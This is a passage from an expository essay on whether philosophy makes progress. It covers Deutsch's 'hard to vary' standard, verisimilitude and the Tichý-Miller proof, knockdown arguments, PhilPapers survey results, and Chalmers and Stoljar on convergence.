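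Deutsch's standard also applies to the presentist's special frame. That frame could belong to the commuter at her bus stop, the walker, or a planet in Andromeda, and the predictions would be the same. A presentist who picks one has no more reason for his choice than the Greeks had for the seed. He does better if he adopts the cosmic time of general relativity, because then the arrangement of matter in the universe determines which frame is special.

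### False philosophy and bad philosophy

Deutsch doesn't think a false philosophical theory is disgraceful, since error is the normal condition of human knowledge. He uses the term "bad philosophy" only for views that are false and also prevent other knowledge from growing. An example is the parent's "Because I say so", which would answer any question equally well and discourages the child from asking another.

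His main example is positivism. Nineteenth-century positivists held that scientists should remove from their theories whatever they hadn't derived from observation. Deutsch, like Popper, thinks nobody derives theories from observation, so in practice the positivists removed whatever they happened to distrust. The physicist Ernst Mach distrusted atoms because they were too small to see. He and other positivists attacked Ludwig Boltzmann for using atoms to connect the theory of heat with mechanics. The logical positivists of the Vienna Circle went further with their verification principle, which threatened to make all of philosophy meaningless, including the principle itself.

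Deutsch explains what was wrong with Mach's objection by applying it to dinosaurs. Someone could claim that dinosaurs are only a way of talking about the sensations palaeontologists have when they look at fossils, and no fossil could refute him. But he could dismiss anything in the same way, so his claim is no argument against dinosaurs in particular. Deutsch thinks argument rarely defeats people who rely on such general-purpose denials, and that progress works better. If Mach could watch atoms on a screen today, he could still insist that he saw only a screen, but Deutsch expects he would eventually get tired of saying so.

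It is harder to show that a philosophy prevents knowledge from growing than to show that it is false. Deutsch himself reports that Mach's positivism spurred Einstein to drop Newton's assumption that time flows at the same rate for everyone. But positivism also hindered atomic theory. Sound views can also hinder knowledge, as when the rationalists' justified contempt for astrology led Galileo to deny the moon's influence on the tides.

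Deutsch's modern example is the attitude that physicists should use quantum theory to predict results and not ask what it describes. MacFarlane replies in a friendly review, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, that the lack of a convincing realist version hasn't significantly handicapped quantum physics or its technology. Deutsch's own career is some evidence against this, because he proposed a universal quantum computer in 1985 while defending the many-worlds theory, which most physicists had ignored. In the Times Higher Education review *The Beginning of Infinity*, the reviewer objects that nobody can explain the principles of a fundamental theory and that physicists simply postulate them. That may be true of whatever theory turns out to be fundamental, but physicists can't know in advance that they have reached it.

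The physicist Howard Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls its account of twentieth-century philosophy "close to caricature". This is fair, because Deutsch treats the logical positivists as trying in vain to escape self-refutation and doesn't discuss Carnap's answer that their verification principle was a proposal.

### Who counts the variations?

Deutsch offers no way to measure how hard a theory is to vary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on explaining what happens inside neural networks, proposes a formula:

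> hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

The score of an explanation E depends on its accuracy, Acc(E), and its complexity, k(E). E is hard to vary if its score is at a local maximum, meaning that small changes to E lower the score. The Persephone myth fails this test because replacing the seed with a curse doesn't lower its score.

Using the formula requires choosing a measure of complexity and deciding which changes count as small. If complexity means length, it depends on the language. A people with one word for the whole story of Persephone could state their theory of winter more briefly than we can state ours. In philosophy, if accuracy means agreement with observation, rival theories are often equally accurate, and the formula ranks them by simplicity alone. Deutsch didn't intend that, and he points out that "Demeter did it" is a very simple explanation and very easy to vary.

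Some readers have suspected that by "hard to vary" Deutsch means only simplicity. In *David Deutsch*, an online discussion of one of his talks, one reader concludes that the phrase just means lacking unnecessary details. Another disagrees, because "Everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary details and is still a bad explanation. Like Adler's psychology, it fits any behaviour, because its defender can always find an interest that would explain it. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, compares Deutsch's standard with the balance statisticians try to strike between models too rigid to fit the data and models flexible enough to fit anything.

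People also can't count variations they haven't thought of. For two centuries nobody found a serious alternative to Newton's theory of gravitation, which was a good explanation by Deutsch's standard but false. Deutsch accepts this, and says that a good explanation stops being one when new observations refute it, because it then has more to explain.

In clear cases a critic can ask what each part of a theory contributes, without having to count the parts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent 2 in Newton's law of gravitation to about 2.00000016 to account for Mercury's orbit. The exact value 2 fits the geometry of a sphere, whose surface grows with the square of its radius. The only reason for Hall's value was Mercury's orbit. Similarly, somebody might avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by holding that an extra life improves a population only if that life's welfare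 is above 10. She then has to explain why the threshold is 10 and not 9 or 11. The total view's threshold of zero isn't arbitrary in this way, but the average view has no adjustable number either, so this doesn't settle which of the two is better.

### Simplicity, strength and price

Williamson thinks philosophers should compare theories by abduction, as scientists do, preferring the theory that best explains what we know. He looks for simplicity, fit with the evidence, and strength, which is how much a theory entails. He uses a burning candle to show why one of these qualities isn't enough. "The candle gets shorter" is simple and fits every measurement, but it leaves out nearly everything we want to know. A cubic curve for the candle's length is strong but complicated, while a straight line is simple and strong but fits the measurements slightly less well.

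Williamson applies the method even to logic. The rivals of classical logic are usually weaker, so they explain less, and he thinks that avoiding a few puzzles isn't worth the loss. He therefore accepts that a single hair separates bald people from everyone else.

For Williamson, evidence includes everything we know, not just what we observe. Abduction can therefore help us choose between philosophical theories, even though rivals often agree about observations. If we know that Moore's pencil exists, that is evidence against Hume's principles. But a follower of Hume will deny that we know it, and we can't use simplicity and strength to decide who is right about the evidence.

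David Lewis was more explicit about the trade-offs. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) he argued that there are countless universes besides ours, just as real, and that everything that could have happened here does happen in one of them. (They aren't the branches of the many-worlds theory, since no physical process connects them with us.) When we say that the commuter could have missed her bus, we mean that in some other universe a woman very like her did. Most philosophers found this incredible, and Lewis listed that as a disadvantage, but he thought the benefits were greater. With these universes he could define possibility and necessity, and explain what makes statements such as "If she had overslept, she would have missed the bus" true. He compared himself to mathematicians, who accept an enormous realm of sets because it is useful.

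We can compare the surviving theories by asking Bartley's question of all of them together, whether each creates worse difficulties than it removes. Nobody can then hide a theory's drawbacks by ignoring them. But philosophers don't agree on how to weigh the drawbacks, so two people can agree on what they are and still disagree about which theory is better overall. Lewis thought that a theory should assume few kinds of thing, and that it didn't matter how many there were of each kind. By that standard, the extra universes added little to what his theory assumed, because he already believed in one. By the same standard, a solipsist could claim to assume the least of all, since he believes only in thoughts. Deutsch would answer that the solipsist has to leave more unexplained.

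### Is a virtue a reason to believe?

David Miller would object to comparing theories in this way if the purpose is to show which one deserves belief. He holds that reasoning can criticise a theory but never justify it, and writes that "adaptation is not truth and simplicity is not justification". Nothing in logic connects simplicity with truth. Simple theories may often have done well in physics, but expecting the same of the next theory, or of theories in metaphysics, relies on induction, which Miller rejects. Barnum finds the refusal to let evidence make general laws more probable "deeply problematic", and many philosophers agree.

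Miller does allow one kind of comparison. If an observation contradicts theory A but not theory C, we can deduce that, as far as truth is concerned, we shouldn't prefer A to C, since A is false and C might be true. He thinks this is enough for people to learn from experience. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he insisted that scientists want to eliminate falsehoods, and aren't looking for good reasons to think that they have done so. This is a reasonable account of elimination, but it doesn't help us compare two theories that have both survived.

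Popper valued simplicity because he thought simpler theories are easier to refute, a reason Miller can accept. Any two points lie on a straight line, so three measurements can be enough to show that a line is wrong. Some cubic curve passes through any four measurements taken at different times, so refuting the claim that the candle follows a cubic takes at least five. The line is therefore the better guess to try first, even if it is no more likely to be right, because we will find out sooner if it is wrong.

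Deutsch's standard also makes most sense this way. If a theory is hard to vary, its defenders can't escape criticism by changing the details, so criticizing it is effective. He comes close to saying this when he argues that testing is useful only for good explanations. He goes further in *The Fabric of Reality*, where he writes that explanations are "justified by their superior ability" to solve problems compared with their rivals, though Miller would reject the word "justified".

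A critical rationalist can therefore recommend which of two surviving theories to work on but not which to believe, and he may not mind. This limit matters more to a government that has to compare populations of different sizes in its climate policy, because it must act on one view while the critics are still at work. Williamson and Lewis can at least give the government an answer, if it accepts that theories with the virtues they look for tend to be true.

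### Can one false theory be nearer the truth than another?

The surviving theories may all be false. Deutsch describes science as moving from misconceptions to better misconceptions, and Barnum remarks that how this works "is far from settled". Popper also wanted to make sense of how one false theory can be better than another. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson 2016) quotes him hoping to be able to say "with a good conscience" that Einstein's theory of gravity may be false and yet be a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

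Popper called closeness to the truth verisimilitude, and defined it in *Conjectures and Refutations*. The true statements that follow from a theory are its truth content, and the false ones are its falsity content. Theory A is closer to the truth than a different theory B if both of these hold:

- Every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A.
- Every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B.

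Popper's definition works well for true theories. The solar system has eight planets, so "There are between seven and nine planets" is true. It entails more truths than "There is at least one planet," and the definition correctly puts it closer to the whole truth.

In 1974 the Czech philosopher Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Suppose A and B are both false and A is closer. Since A is false, it has at least one false consequence, f. The two theories differ, so either A entails a truth that B doesn't, or B entails a falsehood that A doesn't.

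1. Suppose A entails a truth t that B doesn't entail. Then A also entails "t and f", which is false. By Popper's second condition, B entails "t and f" too. So B entails t after all.
2. Suppose B entails a falsehood g that A doesn't entail. Then B also entails "not-f or g", which is true because f is false. By Popper's first condition, A entails "not-f or g" too. But A entails f, so by disjunctive syllogism A entails g after all.

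Both cases end in contradiction, so A can't be closer than B.

Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. Anna forecast cold, rainy and windy weather, and Ben forecast cold, dry and still weather. Anna did better. But her forecast entails "It will be cold and rainy", which is false and doesn't follow from Ben's, so Popper's second condition fails. Counting true and false consequences doesn't help either, because if we treat logically equivalent statements as one, each forecast entails 64 truths and 64 falsehoods about these three features.

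Popper accepted the criticism within minutes and wondered why he hadn't seen the mistake himself. He was tempted to compare only truth contents, but then anybody could improve a false theory by adding false claims to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains. For example, "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" entails every truth that "There are nine planets" does, and more.

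### Counting mistakes

Tichý and the Finnish philosopher Risto Hilpinen suggested starting from how closely different possible situations resemble the actual one. In the weather example we can count mistakes. Anna's forecast contains one and Ben's contains three. A less specific claim leaves several possibilities open, and one simple proposal is to average the mistakes over all of them. With hot, rainy and windy weather as the truth, and "cold", "dry" and "still" as the opposites, some results are:

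| Claim | True or false | Mistakes in each possibility it leaves open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | True | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | True | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | False | 1 | 1 |
| Hot or cold | True | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Cold, rainy and still | False | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | False | 3 | 3 |

This ranks false forecasts sensibly, and it puts a good false forecast ahead of an empty truth such as "It will be hot or cold." But it can also count a forecaster who learns more as moving away from the truth. "It will be hot or dry" is true and averages 1.5, while the weaker truth "It will be hot, dry or windy" averages about 1.43.

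Miller found a more serious difficulty. Call weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Today's weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and the two forecasts come out like this:

| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
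| Ben: cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Neither forecast has changed, but now Ben's is better. The new words seem contrived to us, but "rainy" would seem contrived to somebody who grew up with them, since it would mean weather that is either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan.

The natural reply is that rain is a real feature of the world, which we can collect in a gauge, while Minnesotan days may have nothing in common. Lewis held a similar view, that some properties mark real similarities and others group things arbitrarily. That seems right, but we learn which properties are real from our present theories, so a ranking of theories by closeness to the truth will depend on those theories too. Measures of how hard an explanation is to vary had the same problem, because they also depend on the choice of vocabulary.

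Other philosophers have kept Popper's idea of counting consequences but count only the relevant ones, so a theory gets no credit or blame for artificial combinations like "t and f". Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proves that combining the strongest version of the likeness approach with the main demand of either the content or the consequence approach brings back Popper's problem, so theorists have to give something up. The overview on PhilArchive describes ongoing research with several partly conflicting definitions.

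### Progress in philosophy

The newer definitions work best where theories disagree about numbers or about a list of features. Einstein predicted that starlight would bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc at the edge of the sun, twice the Newtonian figure. The measured value is close to Einstein's, so at least on this question it is easy to see what being closer to the truth means.

Philosophical theories often fit these definitions badly. An analysis of knowledge is supposed to hold in every possible case, so a false one couldn't have been true and leaves no possibilities to average. This method therefore can't rank one false analysis of knowledge above another, just as it can't rank "7 + 5 = 13" above "7 + 5 = 113", although the first looks much closer to the truth.

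It is still reasonable to say that some false analyses are closer to the truth than others. Weatherson's joke theory, on which everyone knows every truth, does far worse than justified true belief, which fails only in a few strange cases. But this comparison ranks the theories only on a list of cases that both sides accept. Someone who gave most weight to Gettier's stories, or added many more of them to the list, could make justified true belief look much worse.

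Popper warned that even a perfect definition of verisimilitude (closeness to the truth) would not come with a criterion for applying it, just as we cannot use a definition of truth to work out which statements are true. The claim that philosophers are closer to the truth about knowledge than they were in 1963 is therefore another conjecture. A critic can test it by asking which questions the newer theories answer better, and whether they have lost any good answers that the older theory gave. This is possible when both sides agree on the questions, but much harder with presentism and eternalism, where Putnam came to doubt that the central question was a real one.

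## How much philosophy has been eliminated

Some philosophers doubt that many philosophical theories are ever eliminated. David Lewis wrote in 1983 that philosophical theories "are never refuted conclusively", then added in brackets that Gödel and Gettier may have done it. *Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne 2013) quotes this alongside a similar claim by Peter van Inwagen, that no philosophical argument is compelling to every qualified philosopher. If they are right, philosophers have produced at most two conclusive refutations in centuries of looking for contradictions and counterexamples.

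Many mathematicians had hoped for a list of axioms from which every truth of arithmetic would follow. In 1931 Gödel proved that if a list of axioms is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and could be written out by a machine, there is some arithmetical statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

### A refutation by Lewis himself

Lewis could have added one of his own results. How likely is it that if a die lands on an even number, it will land on six? Most people say one in three, because six is one of the three even numbers. This suggests a theory of what "if" means, on which the probability of "if A, then B" is always the probability of B given A.

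In 1976 Lewis published a proof that the theory fails. Write P for probability, A → B for "if A, then B", and P(B | A) for the probability of B given A:

1. P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) × P(B) + P(A → B | not B) × P(not B). (A rule of probability, since B is either true or false.)
2. P(A → B | B) = P(B | A and B) = 1. (The theory, applied after we learn that B is true.)
3. P(A → B | not B) = P(B | A and not B) = 0. (The theory, applied after we learn that B is false.)
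4. So P(A → B) = P(B).
5. But the theory says that P(A → B) = P(B | A). So P(B | A) = P(B).

Line 5 says that learning A never changes the probability of B. For the die, this would mean that one third equals one sixth.

The proof is about as strong as philosophical refutations get, but a defender of the theory can still reject the assumption in lines 2 and 3 that "if A, then B" means the same thing before and after we learn about B. The defender can hold instead that the meaning of an "if" statement depends on what the speaker knows. The proof has eliminated the original theory, but a more complicated one has replaced it.

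### Van Inwagen's neutral audience

Van Inwagen set out a test for philosophical arguments in *The Problem of Evil* (2006), where he wanted to show that suffering doesn't disprove the existence of God. *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2007) describes two stricter tests that he rejected. One required a successful argument to convince every rational person, and the other required it to convert a determined opponent. He thought no philosophical argument could do either.

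Van Inwagen instead imagines a debate. Two people argue over a claim in front of an audience that doesn't lean either way. Everyone has unlimited time and is as intelligent and fair-minded as possible. An argument succeeds if its proponent could use it to convince the audience of the claim. He thinks that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion passes this test either.

Nobody can hold such a debate, so his evidence is that real philosophers go on disagreeing. McGrath and Kelly, in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, object to the test. They add that even if it is the right one, continuing disagreement is not a good reason to think every argument fails it. Real philosophers are busy, they have reputations to protect, and most took sides long ago.

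Van Inwagen's own examples make the inference look weaker still. He says that some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever and know all the evidence, but he calls them "intellectually perverse", so their dissent doesn't count against the geologists. When he learned that the logician László Kalmár doubted a famous thesis about computation, he was unwilling to call Kalmár irrational, and he stopped thinking that anyone had proved the thesis. Informed people rejected an argument in both cases, but van Inwagen drew opposite conclusions because he had already judged Kalmár to be reasonable and the flat-earthers to be unreasonable.

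Fischer and Tognazzini object that van Inwagen rejects the stricter tests because no argument could pass them, but also thinks that no argument for a substantive conclusion passes his own. They suggest that an argument might succeed by making a neutral listener somewhat more inclined to accept its conclusion. Nathan Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, points out that van Inwagen compares his audience to a criminal jury, which must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. A jury needs that standard because it is deciding whether to punish somebody, while the audience is only deciding what to believe. Hanna asks for no more evidence than it would take to know the conclusion if it were true, which for him may mean only showing that it is more likely than not.

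These weaker tests give a fairer account of what philosophers achieve, but an argument can pass one without eliminating any theory. If each side in a dispute can make a neutral listener a little more inclined to agree with it, both sides have passed the test and neither theory has been eliminated.

### Borrowing a refutation from geology

Ballantyne defines a knockdown argument as one whose conclusion a person would be strongly irrational not to accept if she understands the argument and has no reason to doubt that she does. Agreement among experts doesn't make an argument knockdown, since experts can share a bias. The condition about doubt covers someone who wrongly believes that she has just eaten a hallucinogenic cactus. She may understand a perfect proof and still be sensible to wait until tomorrow before accepting it.

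On this definition a knockdown argument can have a false conclusion. Ballantyne thinks physicists before 1905 plausibly had knockdown arguments for the ether's existence.

He then argues against van Inwagen, who accepts that geologists have established that the continents are moving. If they are, then something moves, which the ancient Greek philosopher Zeno denied. Similarly, historians have established that the jazz pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world didn't come into existence five minutes ago, complete with false memories and old-looking documents. If the premises are established and the conclusions obviously follow, the conclusions seem to be established too, and they are philosophical.

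Keller (2015), in *On Knockdown Arguments*, replies that an argument can be knockdown in an ordinary setting but beg the question when used to support a philosophical conclusion. This seems right about the pianist. Historians trust his birth certificate because they assume it is as old as it looks. Anyone who thinks the world is five minutes old will say the certificate is too.

Ballantyne replies to this kind of objection that philosophers should celebrate any conclusion of theirs that meets the standards of geology, whatever stricter standards they might invent. I think that is reasonable, since Moore reasoned the same way about his pencil. But the theories that such arguments eliminate already had hardly any supporters. The arguments don't eliminate the total view in population ethics, for example, because no established fact of geology contradicts it.

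### What philosophers said in 2009 and 2020

To find out which theories philosophers hold, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the PhilPapers database of philosophical work, surveyed the profession in November 2009. They sent 30 questions to all 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries. They report in *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) that 931 people, or 47%, completed the survey.

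In 2020 they sent a new survey to 7,685 philosophers, including people all over the world who publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The survey now had 100 questions. Everyone got the same 40, plus ten chosen at random from the other 60, and could go on to answer the rest.

In the 2009 survey, philosophers agreed most strongly that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it, which 82% accepted or leaned towards. For atheism the figure was 73%. On 23 of the 30 questions, no answer reached 60%. Philosophers divided almost evenly over whether abstract objects such as numbers exist, with 39% saying yes and 38% no. In 2020, this view about the external world still had the most support of any answer to the forty main questions, at just under 80%. On time travel, 42% thought it possible in principle and 41% thought it impossible.

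The 2020 answers also show how theories have fared after well-known criticism. These figures leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the subject:

| Theory | Well-known objection | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is justified true belief | Gettier's cases | 23.6% |
| Only the present exists | Relativity has no universal present | 18.4% |
| Some contradictions are true | Everything would follow from them | 12.4% |
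| Mathematics is part of logic | Russell's paradox | 11.8% |
| The external world is mental (idealism) | It explains nothing that realism doesn't | 6.6% |
| Mathematics is a game with symbols (formalism) | Gödel's theorem | 6.2% |
| What we directly see is a private mental image | Many arguments, none decisive alone | 5.0% |
| Other possible worlds are as real as ours | Hardly anyone can believe it | 4.6% |

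None of these theories has disappeared. The first figure is the most striking, given what Lewis said about Gettier. The survey used short labels without definitions, so some of the 242 people who chose justified true belief may have meant a repaired version. But they could have chosen "other analysis", as 330 people did.

Bourget and Chalmers measured change since 2009 by comparing only similar departments. The share of philosophers who favoured classical logic alone fell from 52% to 40%, but support for its rivals rose only from 15% to 17%. The rest of the change was a rise in "other" answers, which included endorsing both and skipping the question. The leading view changed on two questions, but only because opinion had been almost evenly divided. On one of these, whether beauty is objective, 41% said yes and 35% said no in 2009. In 2020 both shares rounded to 38%, with "subjective" just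 ahead. Among people who answered both times, most views gained or lost less than two points.

The results depend a good deal on who answers. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion who took a side, 78% believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. A theist could attribute this gap to the specialists' expertise, while an atheist could say that believers are more likely to choose the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data can't settle this. They also acknowledge that their survey is strongly biased towards English-language analytic philosophy, the tradition of Frege, Russell and Moore.

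### Chalmers on convergence

*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (Chalmers 2014) uses answers to the 2009 PhilPapers survey to argue that philosophers have not converged on the truth about their big questions as much as mathematicians and natural scientists have about theirs. These questions include whether there is a god, how mind and body are related, and what makes actions right. Chalmers reasons that philosophers have come to agree less than scientists on any answers to their big questions, so they must also have come to agree less on the true ones.

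The second premise could in principle be false, if scientists had converged on falsehoods while philosophers converged more slowly on the truth. Chalmers thinks agreement among scientists is at least as likely to be agreement on the truth as agreement among philosophers is.

For the first premise, Chalmers would have liked surveys of philosophers from 1809 and 1909, and similar surveys of physicists and chemists. Without them, he compared two lists of problems. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems for the new century. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems.

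The comparison may be unfair, because people tend to stop counting a question as philosophy once they can answer it. Physics, psychology and logic were all once part of philosophy. Chalmers replies that the questions reclassified since 1809 are too small a fraction to account for the gap. He adds that anyone who explains the gap this way has admitted that it exists.

Chalmers's explanation is that philosophers' premises are easier to deny. Mathematicians start from axioms that nearly all of them accept, and scientists start from observations that others can repeat. Few premises in philosophy have that status, and those that do rarely lead to surprising conclusions. Someone who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject a premise without giving up much else. Critics therefore eliminate views only in what Chalmers calls "small fragments", and more careful versions replace them. This happened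 to the views of Lewis's opponents after 1976, and to the knowability principle after Fitch's proof.

Convergence would be a sign of success only if philosophers tend to be right when they agree, and Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, asks whether they do. One argument for trusting majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If 1,001 people judge independently and each has a 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, but this falls to about 26% if each person's chance is 49%. Philosophers also don't judge independently, because they read the same papers and learn from the same teachers.

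Philosophers can also share a bias. A 2020 survey asked them whether to switch a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to save the five. Among those who chose one of the two answers to the trolley question, either 89% or 78% would switch, depending on which question came first. The order of the questions doesn't affect what we ought to do, so it shouldn't have affected the answers.

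Philosophers' failure to converge is equally hard to interpret. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* separates pessimism about philosophy as a whole from pessimism about any single philosopher's reasons, and questions both. For example, seven people can disagree about who committed a murder even though one of them has worked it out.

### Do negative results add up?

Van Inwagen observed that if most philosophers agree on anything, it is "a negative thesis". His examples were that formalism is the wrong philosophy of mathematics and that knowledge isn't just justified true belief. The survey supports him on formalism, which only 37 respondents favoured. It doesn't support him on knowledge, because a quarter of respondents chose justified true belief, though they may have misread the question.

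Still, many negative results have wide support, and in principle philosophers could find the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones. If our commuter knows that her bus must be the 12, the 14 or the 20, she can identify it by ruling out the other two. This works because her list is short and complete. The list of possible analyses of knowledge is endless, so ruling out justified true belief removes only one entry and leaves the dozens of repaired analyses that followed.

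Some negative results eliminate much more than others. Ten philosophical claims, each of which we could accept or reject, make 1,024 possible combinations. A proof that five of the claims can't all be true eliminates 32 combinations, or one in 32. A proof that two of them can't both be true eliminates 256, or one in four. So when Arrhenius looked for proofs with fewer and weaker conditions, he was making his contradictions harder to escape and also ruling out more theories at once, including theories that nobody had thought of yet. A counterexample to one analysis of knowledge rules out far fewer.

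Counting combinations is a limited measure, because some combinations matter much more than others. A proof that eliminates one combination in 32 is important if most people held it.

I think conjecture and refutation works in philosophy, though more slowly than Popper's examples from science suggest. Philosophers can show that certain claims are inconsistent, and those results tend to last. They are much worse at eliminating a single claim, because an inconsistency doesn't show which claim is false (the Duhem–Quine problem).

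### Refuted or out of fashion

Some theories lose their supporters without anyone refuting them. Others have a reputation for being dead that they don't deserve.

Philosophers generally agree that logical positivism failed, and in 1967 the historian of philosophy John Passmore declared it as dead as a philosophical movement ever becomes. The usual reasons given are that its verification principle refutes itself and that Quine attacked the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements in 1951. But Carnap had an answer to the charge of self-refutation, and 65% of the philosophers in the 2009 survey accepted the distinction.

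Bourget and Chalmers use this distinction to show how a false reputation can do harm. They imagine a philosopher who accepts the distinction but leaves it out of an article because she wrongly believes that most of her colleagues reject it. Her article is worse as a result. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to predict the results of the 2009 survey, many predictions were far off.

Essentialism is a clearer case of a theory that came back. It is the view, held since Aristotle, that things have some properties necessarily and others by accident. In 1960 Quine argued that this makes no sense, using the example of a mathematician who rides a bicycle. Mathematicians, we might say, are necessarily rational but not necessarily two-legged, and cyclists are necessarily two-legged but not necessarily rational. Quine thought whether this man is necessarily rational or necessarily two-legged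 depends on whether we describe him as a mathematician or as a cyclist, and that there is no further fact about the man himself.

Quine had assumed that necessity could come only from the meanings of words. The American philosopher Saul Kripke answered him in lectures in 1970. The winner of the 1968 presidential election must have won, because that is what "winner" means. But if we ask about the man himself, Richard Nixon might have lost. In the same way, we can ask whether a lump of gold could have had a different atomic number. Kripke thought that it couldn't, because nothing whose atoms didn't have 79 protons would be gold. Chemists had to discover gold's atomic number, so this isn't true by definition. Kripke's examples gave philosophers a reason to reject Quine's assumption, and many now take essences seriously again.

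Panpsychism is the view that something like consciousness is present throughout nature, even in particles. Several leading thinkers of the nineteenth century held it, but most philosophers of the mid-twentieth century thought it barely worth discussing. They did have one good objection, which the psychologist William James had raised in 1890. If twelve men each think hard about one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody thinks the whole sentence. Similarly, it is hard to see how billions of tiny minds could add up to one of ours.

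Panpsychists haven't solved this problem. Their view returned because its main rivals ran into trouble. Some philosophers, Chalmers among them, became convinced that no description of the brain's workings would explain why we have conscious experience. Panpsychists could then use Russell's old suggestion that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself. In 2020, 7.5% of respondents to a question about consciousness favoured panpsychism, but only 2% of respondents to another question said that some particles are conscious. Perhaps the other panpsychists think that particles have only a primitive forerunner of consciousness.

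These histories help to separate refutation from fashion. To revive essentialism, Kripke had to find the faulty assumption in Quine's argument. To revive logicism, the neo-logicists had to replace the axiom that Russell had shown to be inconsistent. Panpsychism had disappeared without being refuted, so its revival required only a change of mind about the alternatives. If nobody can name an argument that philosophers would have to answer to revive a vanished theory, critics never eliminated it.

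### Solved problems and their successors

Most philosophers think philosophy makes at least some progress. In a 2020 survey, 42% said there is a lot of philosophical progress, 47% said there is a little, and 4% said there is none.

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar defends what he calls reasonable optimism. In *Philosophical Progress* (2017) he argues that philosophers do solve problems, but people miss this because a new problem on the same topic replaces the old one. Descartes, for example, thought that matter had only size, shape and motion, and he couldn't see how a machine made of it could hold a conversation. Physicists gave up that picture of matter long ago. Philosophers still argue about mind and body, but they now ask why the processes that physicists and biologists describe should come with experience. This fits Popper's four-step schema, in which work on one problem leads to a new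 one.

Whether Stoljar or Chalmers is right depends partly on how we state the questions. "Is there a god?" will be the same question in 2109, with no successor to replace it. "Can matter that has only size, shape and motion think?" is no longer a live question, because there is no such matter. Chalmers compared mathematicians' precise problems with Russell's broad ones, which are harder to settle. If he had asked which specific puzzles of 1912 still trouble anyone, philosophy would probably have done better. But Stoljar also has to show that philosophers solved the old problems rather than just losing interest in them.

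In *What Philosophers Know* (2009), Gary Gutting examined well-known works of recent philosophy, including Quine's, Kripke's and Gettier's. He concluded that their arguments often prove less than people say, but that philosophers have still built up a body of knowledge. Much of it concerns distinctions, and what a given theory can and can't do. Kripke's distinction between what is necessary and what we can know without observation, for example, is useful even to philosophers who reject his claims about essences.

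Balcerak Jackson suggests that philosophers, like scientists, arrive at partial and approximate solutions, according to *Disagreement and Progress in Philosophy and in Empirical Sciences* (2021). Dellsén, Lawler and Norton note in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress* that nearly everyone in the debate assumes widespread disagreement would undermine progress, and they ask how.

Philosophers now divide big questions into thousands of small ones, as scientists do, but they are reluctant to rely on one another's answers. In *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), Lewis Ross, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that a smaller group whose members share assumptions can rely on each other and may even find the truth while the rest of the profession disagrees. If one such group has already solved the problem of free will, an outsider can't easily tell which one, because she would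 have to examine the assumptions that its members have agreed not to argue about.
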